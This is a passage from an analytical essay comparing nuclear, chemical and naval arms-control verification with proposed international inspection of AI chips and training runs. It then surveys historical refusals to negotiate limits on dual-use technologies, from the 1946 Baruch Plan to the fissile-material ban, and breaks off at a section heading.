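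Both former parties to New START could now expand their deployed arsenals quickly by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that doing this to the maximum would nearly double both deployed arsenals, though it considers that highly unlikely. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned that Russia could sprint ahead in such a race. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they gave no timetable and did not mention negotiations on a reduction treaty.

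### Nuclear material and the sites nobody declared

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and commits its other members never to acquire them. Those members must declare their nuclear material and accept IAEA inspections, a system called safeguards. Inspectors track uranium and plutonium because obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb.

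The agency tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of what one bomb requires. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of the isotope U-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think a bomb could need between an eighth and a half as much. Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can detect missing material without measuring everything precisely. Suppose a plant stores plutonium in 100 cans, and the operator removes 8 kilograms by taking 800 grams from each of ten. An inspector who carefully measures 20 random cans has about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of those ten, roughly the agency's target for its most sensitive material. If the operator emptied a single can instead, the sample would miss it four times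 out of five, so inspectors also make a quick, rough check of many more cans.

Nuclear safeguards have worked well where inspectors had material to count. Baker found no case in about fifty years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under full safeguards. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead. Inspectors applying ordinary safeguards hardly looked for undeclared sites, and they missed these. Iraq ran part of its programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting, and the International Atomic Energy Agency learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

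The negotiators of the original system left this gap deliberately. They expected intelligence agencies to find secret sites, thought that few states could build a complete fuel cycle, and considered wider access politically impossible. After Iraq, the IAEA offered states an Additional Protocol that allows inspectors to visit almost any location and swab surfaces for particles of nuclear material. The IAEA still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

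Under this stronger system, inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran. This is the only known case of a state pursuing nuclear weapons while the protocol was in force, and a single success is weak evidence that the system reliably catches cheating. A system that caught only half of all cheats would have the same record half the time. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with the protocol.

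Even false declarations can help inspectors. Syria said that it had bought large amounts of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation, for hospital treatment rooms. But the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had cancelled the remaining deliveries after Israel bombed a suspicious building in 2007. The IAEA later concluded that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor.

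Detection did not always stop a weapons programme. The first inspections under full safeguards in North Korea showed that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. After years of diplomacy, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

### Chemical plants and the inspection nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague watched states destroy every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes in all. The United States was the last to finish, in 2023.

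The inspectors also visit ordinary industrial plants. Thiodiglycol is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas, so the convention cannot ban it outright. Companies declare plants that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts, and the OPCW carries out roughly 240 industry inspections in a normal year. The legality of an unlisted chemical depends on its purpose, so chlorine is legal for treating water but illegal as a weapon.

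Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back. In 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. The violation came to light through victims and samples from the attack sites rather than through routine inspections of declared plants. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate, and the convention's other members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. Egel and Vaynman note that Syria's violations did not lead other states to abandon the ban.

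Any member can also demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, declared or not, on as little as twelve hours' notice. No member has done so. Andersson Sundén and his colleagues explain that such inspections go unused when the violator has a powerful ally. An accuser might also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing.

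The procedure also lets the host delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country. This weakness would matter more for AI, because a data-centre operator could delete a model and its training records in much less time, whereas traces of nerve agent can survive a hurried clean-up.

### Battleships without inspectors

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, Japan to 315,000 tons, and France and Italy to less. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. Governments checked each other's compliance through naval attachés, newspapers and spies.

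Japan, the weaker party, accepted a ratio of ten to six. In return, the treaty limited fortified bases in the Pacific, which made it harder for the American and British fleets to fight near Japan. *The Purposes of Arms Control* therefore treats the naval agreements both as attempts to make attack more difficult and as attempts by the stronger powers to lock in an advantage.

Observers could count battleships but could not verify their tonnage. Germany accepted similar limits in the 1930s, then built the *Bismarck* and declared it at 35,000 tons, though it displaced more than 41,000. Japan also built ships heavier than it admitted. Competition moved to cruisers, whose numbers the 1922 treaty had left open, until another treaty limited them in 1930. Japan later demanded equality, failed to get it, and gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw. Because it left openly, at the end of 1936, better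 inspections would not have saved the agreement.

### Chips in place of plutonium

Baker, who did this research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, draws the most hopeful conclusion from the nuclear record, which is that inspectors could account for AI chips much as they account for uranium. The supply chain for chips is also more concentrated than the one for uranium.

A limit aimed at large projects can also be checked with a small random sample, as long as the chips are registered in the first place. Suppose a country has registered 100,000 AI chips and secretly moves 1,000 of them, which would need about twelve days to finish a training run large enough to be banned under the MIRI draft. An inspector who looked for 230 random chips would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the country moved only 16 chips, the draft's threshold, the inspector would have to look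 for about 13,400 to have the same chance.

Unregistered chips are harder to find than uranium. Enrichment plants release distinctive particles, and nuclear tests shake the ground. A worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, and Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that trained experts can independently check a physical measurement, but nobody has a method for examining a neural network's capabilities that the whole field would accept as conclusive.

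Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful for a bomb in 2050 as it is today, but an AI inspectorate would also have to keep lowering its equivalent of a significant quantity as algorithms improved.

Baker's conclusion depends on engineers first developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on states setting up an initial inspection system that they can strengthen later. If both happen, Baker argues, each foreseeable difficulty would be one that some nuclear regime has managed. States have revealed the locations of secret bases, let inspectors stand near sensitive equipment and paid for regular visits to civilian plants, but they did not do all this under one agreement. The superpowers opened missile bases to each other, while the IAEA mainly inspected civilian facilities in countries that had promised not to build weapons. An AI treaty between the United States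 and China might need to combine superpower inspectors, intrusive access and private industry.

### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

Critics of the nuclear analogy usually start with the breadth of AI's uses. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that the comparison is conceptually flawed because a general-purpose technology differs so much from nuclear technology. They also fear that the comparison makes people too optimistic about stopping the spread of models. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's security research centre CISAC, objects instead to equating AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack, which it says encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous.

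Nuclear and chemical technology, like AI, are hard to sort into civilian and military. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and inspectors tell which by measuring the level of enrichment. Chlorine and thiodiglycol have both civilian and military uses, so they are fairer comparisons for AI than sarin, which has no civilian use and which Andersson Sundén and his colleagues contrast with AI. Chemical inspectors check whether a plant's equipment and output match its declared business.

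Inspectors may have nothing comparable to measure in AI. A model that can find flaws in software could help someone repair a hospital's computers or break into them. Inspectors would have to judge what the model could do and whether that was dangerous. A compute cap avoids this judgement but also restricts harmless work. The nuclear and chemical regimes, by contrast, let most civilian industry carry on under inspection, which made them much easier for states to accept.

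### Equal rivals, unequal rivals and what the weaker side wants

By the time of SALT, either superpower could have destroyed the other. A few more missiles would not have changed that, so imperfect verification was tolerable. If Russia had deployed 50 more warheads than New START allowed, it would have been about 3 per cent over the limit and no closer to disarming the United States. With AI, a country might worry about even a single hidden project if it fears that its rival could win outright. The size of violation that would matter depends on how close the technology is to giving someone a decisive advantage, and nobody knows how close it is.

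Arms control agreements do not require parity. Egel and Vaynman urge the United States to consider deals with unequal terms, and such deals have precedents. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for security in the Pacific. States without nuclear weapons accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a promise of access to civilian nuclear technology. An offer to China would probably need to include something of similar value.

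People disagree about what China would want from AI limits. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American research institute, argues that China is behind and would benefit from limits that slow everyone else while it tries to speed up. This would be true of a limit that China could evade. If inspectors could hold both sides to the limit, China would stay permanently in second place, which Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse.

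Shared fear has often mattered more to arms control than a balance of forces. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) argues that the great powers have shown little interest in new nuclear agreements because their leaders do not think failing to reach one would do them much harm. During the Cold War, leaders came to fear that harm only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Weisiger says another crisis would not necessarily have the same effect, since a leader might conclude from it that nuclear threats work.

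Scharre and Lamberth (2022), who compared successful and failed attempts to control weapons, describe the same problem as one of desirability. States are more willing to give up a weapon when they find it horrible and less useful in war. The second factor is feasibility, which includes the political conditions that let an agreement hold. Poison gas was a good candidate for control on the first test, but AI is a poor one because armies expect it to be useful for almost everything and few people find it repulsive. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Center for a New American Security, 2022), a version of the same study, describes a ban on all military uses of AI as probably infeasible. Scharre and Lamberth still recommend steps that governments could take now to improve the chances of narrower agreements.

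### Inspecting private companies

Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, but arms inspectors have dealt with private owners before. The IAEA measures material in commercial power stations, and the OPCW visits chemical manufacturers. In both the original nuclear negotiations and those on the Additional Protocol, countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear-armed states offered to place their own commercial plants under safeguards, which reportedly greatly eased this fear. Japan pushed for strict rules against inspectors disclosing what they saw. The IAEA said in 1998 that no government had made a substantiated complaint about a leak since 1970.

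An AI company has more to lose from an inspection than a power station does. An inspector at a power station could learn some trade secrets, but one at an AI company could steal the weights of a leading model, which may be worth billions of dollars and fit on portable drives. This strengthens Baker's case for developing methods that check chips without exposing what is on them. It also weakens the comparison with power station inspections until such methods exist.

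Inspectors also need to understand what they are inspecting. Andersson Sundén and his colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could afford a few hundred AI inspectors at those rates if they wanted to. Three hundred people at $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, about twice the IAEA's verification budget for 2022. Stopping AI companies from hiring them away may be harder.

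### Treaties that move slowly

The OPCW can still use most of the inspection procedures it adopted in 1997, because chemical weapons have changed little. Andersson Sundén and his colleagues estimate that AI capabilities have a cycle of 6 to 24 months. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, the IAEA needed six years to agree on a text for the Additional Protocol, which many states have still not adopted. AI capabilities would go through three to twelve cycles in six years.

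The IAEA made some changes faster because they did not need ratification by national parliaments. After 1991 the agency realised that its existing agreements already allowed it to take environmental samples and ask for building designs earlier. Baker therefore recommends giving an AI inspectorate flexible powers from the start. This would help it keep up with rapid change, but governments would be agreeing to rules they had not seen, and earlier negotiators worried that others could use the same flexibility to weaken inspections.

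Even a treaty that keeps its rules up to date can push competition into whatever it does not count. SALT I was followed by missiles with several warheads, and the Washington Naval Treaty by a race in cruisers. A cap on training compute could push developers towards better algorithms in the same way. The MIRI draft's answer is to ban some kinds of research, but these regimes offer little precedent for that. They restricted objects and some activities but left scientists free to publish most ideas.

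### A weapon that can be copied

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles, and inspectors could see that a missile cut in half would never fly. Inspectors could also watch a company delete an AI model, but they would have no way of knowing whether it had kept a copy.

Nuclear knowledge spreads, and designing a basic bomb is relatively simple, but a design is of little use without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to make. A stolen AI model needs chips to run, but it needs far fewer than training did, and businesses already own large numbers of suitable ones. Controlling chips would therefore limit how many copies someone could run, but it would not stop them from using the model.

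Copying also means that an agreement would have to bind more parties. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that arms control is harder to sustain when more actors can get the technology and when one defection encourages others. New START had only two parties. If companies publish the weights of powerful models, a bilateral agreement on those models would immediately be obsolete, although one on the next, larger training run could still be useful.

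### An inspectorate modelled on the past

Andersson Sundén and his colleagues used the historical record to design an AI treaty organisation. At a research sprint in April 2026, they examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47 per cent of the time. Institutional inspectors used cameras, sensors and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by a rival state.

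The proposal has three parts:

- A global monitoring network would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with whatever information companies volunteered.
- Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a member state asked.
- Certain anomalies in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to make an accusation.

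The automatic trigger is the most original part and responds to the failure of challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would move the political argument earlier, because states would have to agree in advance on what counted as an anomaly. A powerful state could insist on a definition that its own data centres would never meet. It could also refuse to admit inspectors, as Russia did under New START, even after an anomaly had triggered an inspection.

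The treaty data only modestly support the design. They show what negotiators chose, which may not be what worked best, and slightly more than half of the multilateral cases did not use institutional inspectors. If the first agreement were between the United States and China alone, the bilateral pattern would be more relevant, and it favors having American and Chinese officials inspect each other.

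### Does arms control work even for weapons?

All these comparisons assume that earlier regimes made the world safer, which the strategist Colin Gray denied. In *House of Cards* (1992), he argued that arms control must fail between hostile states because the hostility that makes it desirable also makes it impossible. When relations improve, agreements become easy to reach but no longer matter much.

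*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) applies this view to a century of American policy, from the naval treaties to New START. Dodge argues that the United States keeps its promises, and often restrains itself further to honour their "spirit", while authoritarian rivals ignore theirs when they become inconvenient. On this account, Washington wrongly assumes that its adversaries think as it does and will copy its restraint. Dodge points to the large growth in Soviet warheads after the 1972 agreements, and recommends a permanent government team to challenge such assumptions before any new negotiation.

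The record supports part of this. The Soviet Union, Germany, Japan, Iraq and Syria all cheated, and some got away with it for years. But the growth in Soviet warheads does not show that SALT I failed to limit what it covered, because it did not cover warheads, and the United States was adding them too. New START also fits Dodge's argument poorly. Russia shut out the inspectors and stopped sharing data, yet apparently stayed at or very near the limits for three more years. Russia may not have wanted to build more, in which case the treaty changed little, but even then it was not ignoring the agreement to gain an advantage.

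Gray's argument is hard to test because people can describe the same case in opposite ways. Egel and Vaynman cite the INF Treaty as proof that enemies can agree while relations are tense. A follower of Gray would reply that Mikhail Gorbachev was already changing Soviet policy, so relations were improving before the treaty. Unless someone decides in advance what counts as hostile, either side can cite almost any agreement as support.

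The National Institute for Public Policy calls it a category error to count and cap AI like a class of weapons. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability and the real contest as industrial competition over inputs. This is a good objection to treating models like missiles, but a weaker one to a compute limit, which would count the inputs.

### Useful methods, unwilling states

The practical methods from these regimes seem to carry over best. Inspectors of data centres could compare declarations with shipping records, take random samples, monitor what leaves a facility and use several independent checks in case one fails. These methods require equipment that inspectors can count and owners who let them in, but they don't require AI to resemble a nuclear bomb.

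Whether owners will let inspectors in is a political matter, on which the record gives less guidance. Baker shows that acceptance can grow with experience. States came to accept short-notice inspections that they would once have regarded as an intolerable breach of sovereignty, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. But years of successful inspections under New START did not bring the inspectors back once Russia had decided to use arms control as leverage over Ukraine. Weisiger's advice to look for willingness before working on verification fits that case well.

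The choice of cases also makes verification look better than it may be. McNamara, in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), complains that the debate about AI is sometimes too selective about which arms control it considers. Baker studied only agreements that states had made, and the finding of no known major failures applies only to the strongest system of each type. Several of those systems were strong because an earlier one had failed. The Uppsala data have the same limitation, since all 33 treaties are ones that states agreed to. Dodge's emphasis on violations and disappointments distorts the picture in the other direction.

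These cases also don't show how often states could have verified a limit and still declined it. The Soviet Union rejected inspections under SALT but accepted them fifteen years later under the INF Treaty, where the main tools included tape measures and scales. A study of the INF Treaty alone would show that these tools worked but would miss the years when the Soviet Union refused inspections.

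## Historical refusals to negotiate limits on dual-use technology

Governments that refuse a limit usually object to its terms or verification, and rarely say that they do not want one. Historians later try to work out which objection mattered. Five cases since 1945 are documented well enough to compare: atomic energy in 1946, biological weapons in 2001, and the longer disputes over weapons in space, information weapons and fissile material. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each rejected the other's terms. In the other four cases the United States was the main state refusing, partly because of which cases were chosen and how openly it publishes its reasons.

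### Atomic energy in 1946

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it how to eliminate atomic weapons while keeping atomic energy for peaceful use. Only the United States had the bomb. That spring a group of American consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone would not be enough. Making reactor fuel and bomb material involves the same steps until quite late, so an inspector would see much the same thing either way.

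The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking dangerous nuclear work away from states and giving it to an international authority, which would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of producing bomb material. Any such plant outside the authority's control would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants over several countries, so that no country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

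Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as American delegate, presented a harsher version on 14 June. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he demanded that violators be certain of punishment, with no Security Council veto to protect them. He warned that a country which seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, leaving no time for a long debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working, but the Soviet Union would have had to accept a survey of its uranium as a first step.

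Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would promise not to use, make or keep atomic weapons, and would destroy their stocks within three months of signing, according to a cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) sent home that evening. (Zaidi and Dafoe count the three months from the treaty's entry into force.) A committee would then work out methods of control, and the Security Council veto would stay.

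Each side's plan required the other to act first. If the United States destroyed its bombs and Moscow then turned inspectors away, Washington would have lost its main counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe. The Soviet Union risked revealing its mines only for Washington to stall, having learned a great deal while keeping its monopoly on atomic bombs. The American commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies, and that Washington wanted them to give up both before it decided whether to go ahead.

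Most of the public argument was about the veto, which mattered less. Wallace and other critics pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it with or without a vote. At the end of December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council. Washington and Moscow had agreed to talk, and both said they wanted a ban, but each rejected the other's system of checks and order of steps.

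In July Gromyko told the Commission's control committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the Baruch Plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly. Private documents from both sides have since come out. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Molotov's cables with Stalin and a letter from a scientific adviser, who warned in October that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Within weeks Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary and approved adding inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal. The crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, which Stalin had started in August 1945, continued throughout. Gromyko said forty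 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

The American papers show Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief military adviser, telling Baruch that the United States should accept no limit on bomb production until inspection methods had been "developed, tested, and found effective". That is a reasonable condition for a verifiable treaty, but Leahy also set one unrelated to verification. He wanted to wait until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies, because possession of the bomb should help in negotiating them.

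Many American officials also expected the monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too crude to come close to repeating it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe think the negotiations failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, and doubt that more competent diplomacy would have prevented the failure. They write that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating only for propaganda. The Soviet Union also wanted propaganda, as well as any information it could get about the American programme.

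### The biological weapons protocol in 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a legally binding protocol to add declarations, visits to declared facilities and investigations of suspicious ones. By July 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth of Hungary, had a 218-page compromise text, and more than fifty of the roughly fifty-five participating states had backed it as the basis for a final deal.

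On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told delegates that the United States could not support the draft biological weapons protocol "even with changes". *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (International Information Programs, 2001) records his statement. According to the Acronym Institute, Washington also shocked many delegates by rejecting the whole idea of a legally binding protocol. After taking part in the talks for six and a half years, the United States had refused first the proposed checks and then any further mandate to negotiate them.

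Mahley's main argument was that there are too many biological facilities to inspect the way chemical plants are inspected. Only a limited number of plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive, so inspectors can list them all and visit them regularly. But almost any biological facility of some size could make weapons, and Mahley put the number of relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands or tens of thousands. The protocol would have covered an almost random selection of these sites, and inspectors would have visited only a random sample of those covered.

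If a hypothetical country had 10,000 relevant facilities, declared 200 and received inspectors at ten of those in a given year, the average facility would have a one-in-1,000 chance of a visit that year. A weapons programme in an undeclared facility would have no chance of a routine visit. Mahley added that American officials had examined the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful and accurate information.

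Mahley also argued that inspections and declarations would inadvertently reveal commercial and defence secrets. A drug company's production capacity reveals the size of its market and its likely profits, and the layout of a production line may be the source of its advantage. The United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and declaring all of it would have shown an enemy which defences existed. Mahley also complained that some delegations wanted to abolish the export controls that Western states used to keep sensitive equipment from suspected weapons programmes.

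Inspectors could fail to find a weapon and still steal secrets, because they can see a fermenter's size and output but not its purpose. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's theory, any inspection thorough enough to be useful was too intrusive to tolerate.

Supporters of the protocol set a lower standard. They wanted declarations, visits and investigations together to make a government less sure that it could hide a weapons programme, and did not expect a routine visit to uncover one. The Arms Control Association argued before the rejection that the text already satisfied Washington on every point it had called critical, and Mahley acknowledged that it contained several elements the United States had demanded. Washington was therefore objecting to the weakness of a text it had helped to write. American experts also disagreed with one another. At a congressional hearing two weeks before the rejection,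 where Mahley (2001), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, set out the administration's view, another witness, Leonard, said that the protocol was imperfect but would make the United States safer.

Six weeks after the rejection, the New York Times reported on secret American biodefence projects. In one, officials had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts to see whether anyone would notice. The report supports both readings of the American decision, since it shows that Washington had sensitive work to hide and that a weapons plant could be small, cheap and ordinary-looking.

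The protocol might have failed even if the United States had accepted it, because the dispute over export controls was unresolved. The Acronym Institute reports that some delegates suspected colleagues of rushing to endorse the text to "score cheap points" once they expected the United States to refuse it. If so, fewer states were ready to admit inspectors than the long list of supporters suggests.

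### Biological verification since then

The convention's members did not return to verification in earnest until December 2022, when they set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention, including on compliance and verification. The United States welcomed this in a statement that EIN Presswire reposted as *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. It partly reversed its 2001 position by agreeing to discuss verification again, though it had not accepted any particular checks.

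CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the working group was due to finish in December 2025 but could not agree on a report. The draft would set up another group, open to all members, to develop verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones. At the August 2026 session, the American delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). India wanted any verification to apply equally to all members. Iran and Russia had raised objections in several recent sessions.

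By the end of August the delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. But every paragraph is provisional until delegates adopt the whole report by consensus, and the remaining disputes are among the hardest. The Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference warned that the whole process might implode without an agreement, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Twenty-five years after states nearly had a protocol, even complete success there would only give them a mandate to work on verification.

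On 23 September 2025 President Trump also pledged to the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the convention's members to spend less time analysing the proposal's details and to use the political opening.

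The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that Washington published no plan after the speech and submitted no working paper to the December meetings in Geneva, holding a lunchtime event instead. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their voluntary declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification measures at the end of his speech but did not connect them to AI. CBW Events' daily accounts of the August 2026 session record American interventions on funding, experts and legal wording, but no proposal for an AI verification system. By the end of that session, eleven months after the speech, the pledge had changed what Washington said about verification but had not produced a method that anyone could test.

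### Weapons in space

In February 2008 Russia and China presented a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus. Under the treaty, states would promise not to place weapons in orbit and not to use or threaten force against other countries' satellites. The United States declined to negotiate because its 2006 space policy ruled out any new legal regime that would restrict its access to or use of space. It declined again when Russia and China revised the draft in 2014. It was willing to discuss space security, but not to accept a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

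The United States objected that the draft had no verification system, only the possibility of adding one later, and that nobody could reliably tell a weapon in orbit from a harmless satellite. A net for collecting debris, for example, could also capture a working satellite. The United States also pointed out that states could go on building and testing missiles fired at satellites from the ground. The draft covered weapons that interested the United States but not this type, which China had recently tested by destroying one of its own satellites in January 2007.

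This objection to the draft is strong, but it does not fully explain American motives. By leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the United States had freed itself from a ban on space-based missile defences. In 2025 Trump ordered a missile shield that is to include interceptors in orbit. Even a well-verified ban on weapons in space would have conflicted with that plan, so an American government that wanted interceptors would have had reason to refuse it.

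### Information weapons

In September 1998 Russia asked the United Nations to consider the military use of information technology, and it has worked towards a treaty ever since. The United States replied that general principles would be premature and that the existing laws of war already covered cyberattacks. In 2005 it cast the only vote against Russia's annual resolution. Under President Obama it co-sponsored the resolution in 2010, but it has continued to prefer voluntary norms to a treaty.

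Verification was an obvious problem, since the same code can test a network's defences or break through them, and a state can store it anywhere. The more distinctive American objection was to what the proposed limit would cover, because Russia and China used "information security" to include dangerous ideas as well as dangerous software. In 2011 they and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct under which governments would cooperate against information that undermined other countries' political and social stability. Democracies feared that such rules would legitimise censorship.

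Each side could also accuse the other of wanting to restrain only its opponents. The United States had probably the best offensive cyber capability in the world, and researchers attribute the Stuxnet attack, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, to the United States and Israel. Western governments blame Russia for attacks on Ukraine's power grid, which took place while Moscow was calling for a treaty.

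After twenty-seven years, the talks have produced voluntary norms and a permanent UN mechanism for further talks, but no treaty limiting the weapons themselves. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) shows delegates negotiating the final details of the mechanism in July 2025. They adopted it that week.

### Fissile material

In 1993 President Clinton proposed a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, and two years later the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a mandate for an "effectively verifiable" treaty. In July 2004 the Bush administration announced that it still wanted the ban but no longer believed that anyone could verify it effectively. It argued that inspections thorough enough to work would endanger the security interests of important signatories and cost more than many states would pay. In 2006 it proposed a short treaty that kept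 the ban but included no international inspectors.

The argument had some substance. Several navies run their submarines on highly enriched uranium, a use that a treaty on weapons would still allow. They guard the design of the fuel closely, so a state could claim that missing uranium was in a submarine. But the IAEA already inspected enrichment plants in countries without nuclear weapons, and Coe and Vaynman treat this ban as comparatively easy to check.

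The Obama administration reversed the policy in 2009. Enrichment had not become easier to inspect in the previous five years, but the new administration looked at similar evidence and decided that imperfect verification was good enough.

The American reversal did not produce a treaty. The Conference agreed on a programme of work that year, but Pakistan prevented it from starting negotiations. Pakistan says that a ban on new production would leave India with a permanently larger stockpile. It is unusually frank in giving this reason rather than claiming that the ban is unverifiable. Better inspections would make its problem worse by making the gap harder to close.

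### Advantage, verification or propaganda

These cases suggest three explanations for refusal. The leading power may be protecting an advantage, the limit may really be impossible to verify, or the other side may have proposed it as propaganda, expecting a refusal. The table gives a judgement on how well each explanation fits.

| Case | Protecting an advantage | Limit hard to verify | Proposal made for propaganda |
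|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Strong: Washington wanted to keep the bomb's bargaining value | Moderate: raw materials and plants were countable, but only with deep access to a closed country | Strong on both sides |
| Biological protocol, 2001 | Moderate: biodefence and commercial secrets, but no known weapons stock | Strong | Weak for the protocol, possible for some late endorsements |
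| Weapons in space | Strong: missile defence | Strong for objects in orbit | Moderate: the draft spared ground-based missiles |
| Information weapons | Moderate to strong | Strong | Moderate: Russia kept attacking while it proposed limits |
| Fissile material, 2004 | Weak: the United States had already stopped production | Weak to moderate | Weak |

The fissile material case does not fit well with the idea that leading powers simply protect their advantages. The United States had stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and plutonium in 1988, and it had large stocks of both, so a ban would have preserved its lead over newer nuclear powers. If it had simply been protecting that lead, it should have welcomed a treaty with inspections, but it wanted one without them. A desire to protect secrets or a dislike of international inspection would explain this position better.

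A proposal can also be better propaganda when compliance would be hard to verify. A government that offers a limit nobody can check gains credit for the offer, and could cheat if its rival accepted. Evidence that the proposer acted in bad faith therefore does not show that the refuser's technical objection was false. The space draft may have been both unverifiable and offered in bad faith.

The evidence is much better for 1946 than for the later cases. Historians can compare public speeches with Leahy's letter and Stalin's cables, and in both capitals they find motives that the speakers left out. For 2001 and 2004, most of the available evidence is officials' public statements, and there is no reason to think these are more complete than Baruch's or Gromyko's were. Five cases are also too few to separate causes that usually occur together, and the sample misses cases in which a government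 quietly discouraged a proposal before anyone made it.

### Whether "unverifiable" was a finding or a pretext

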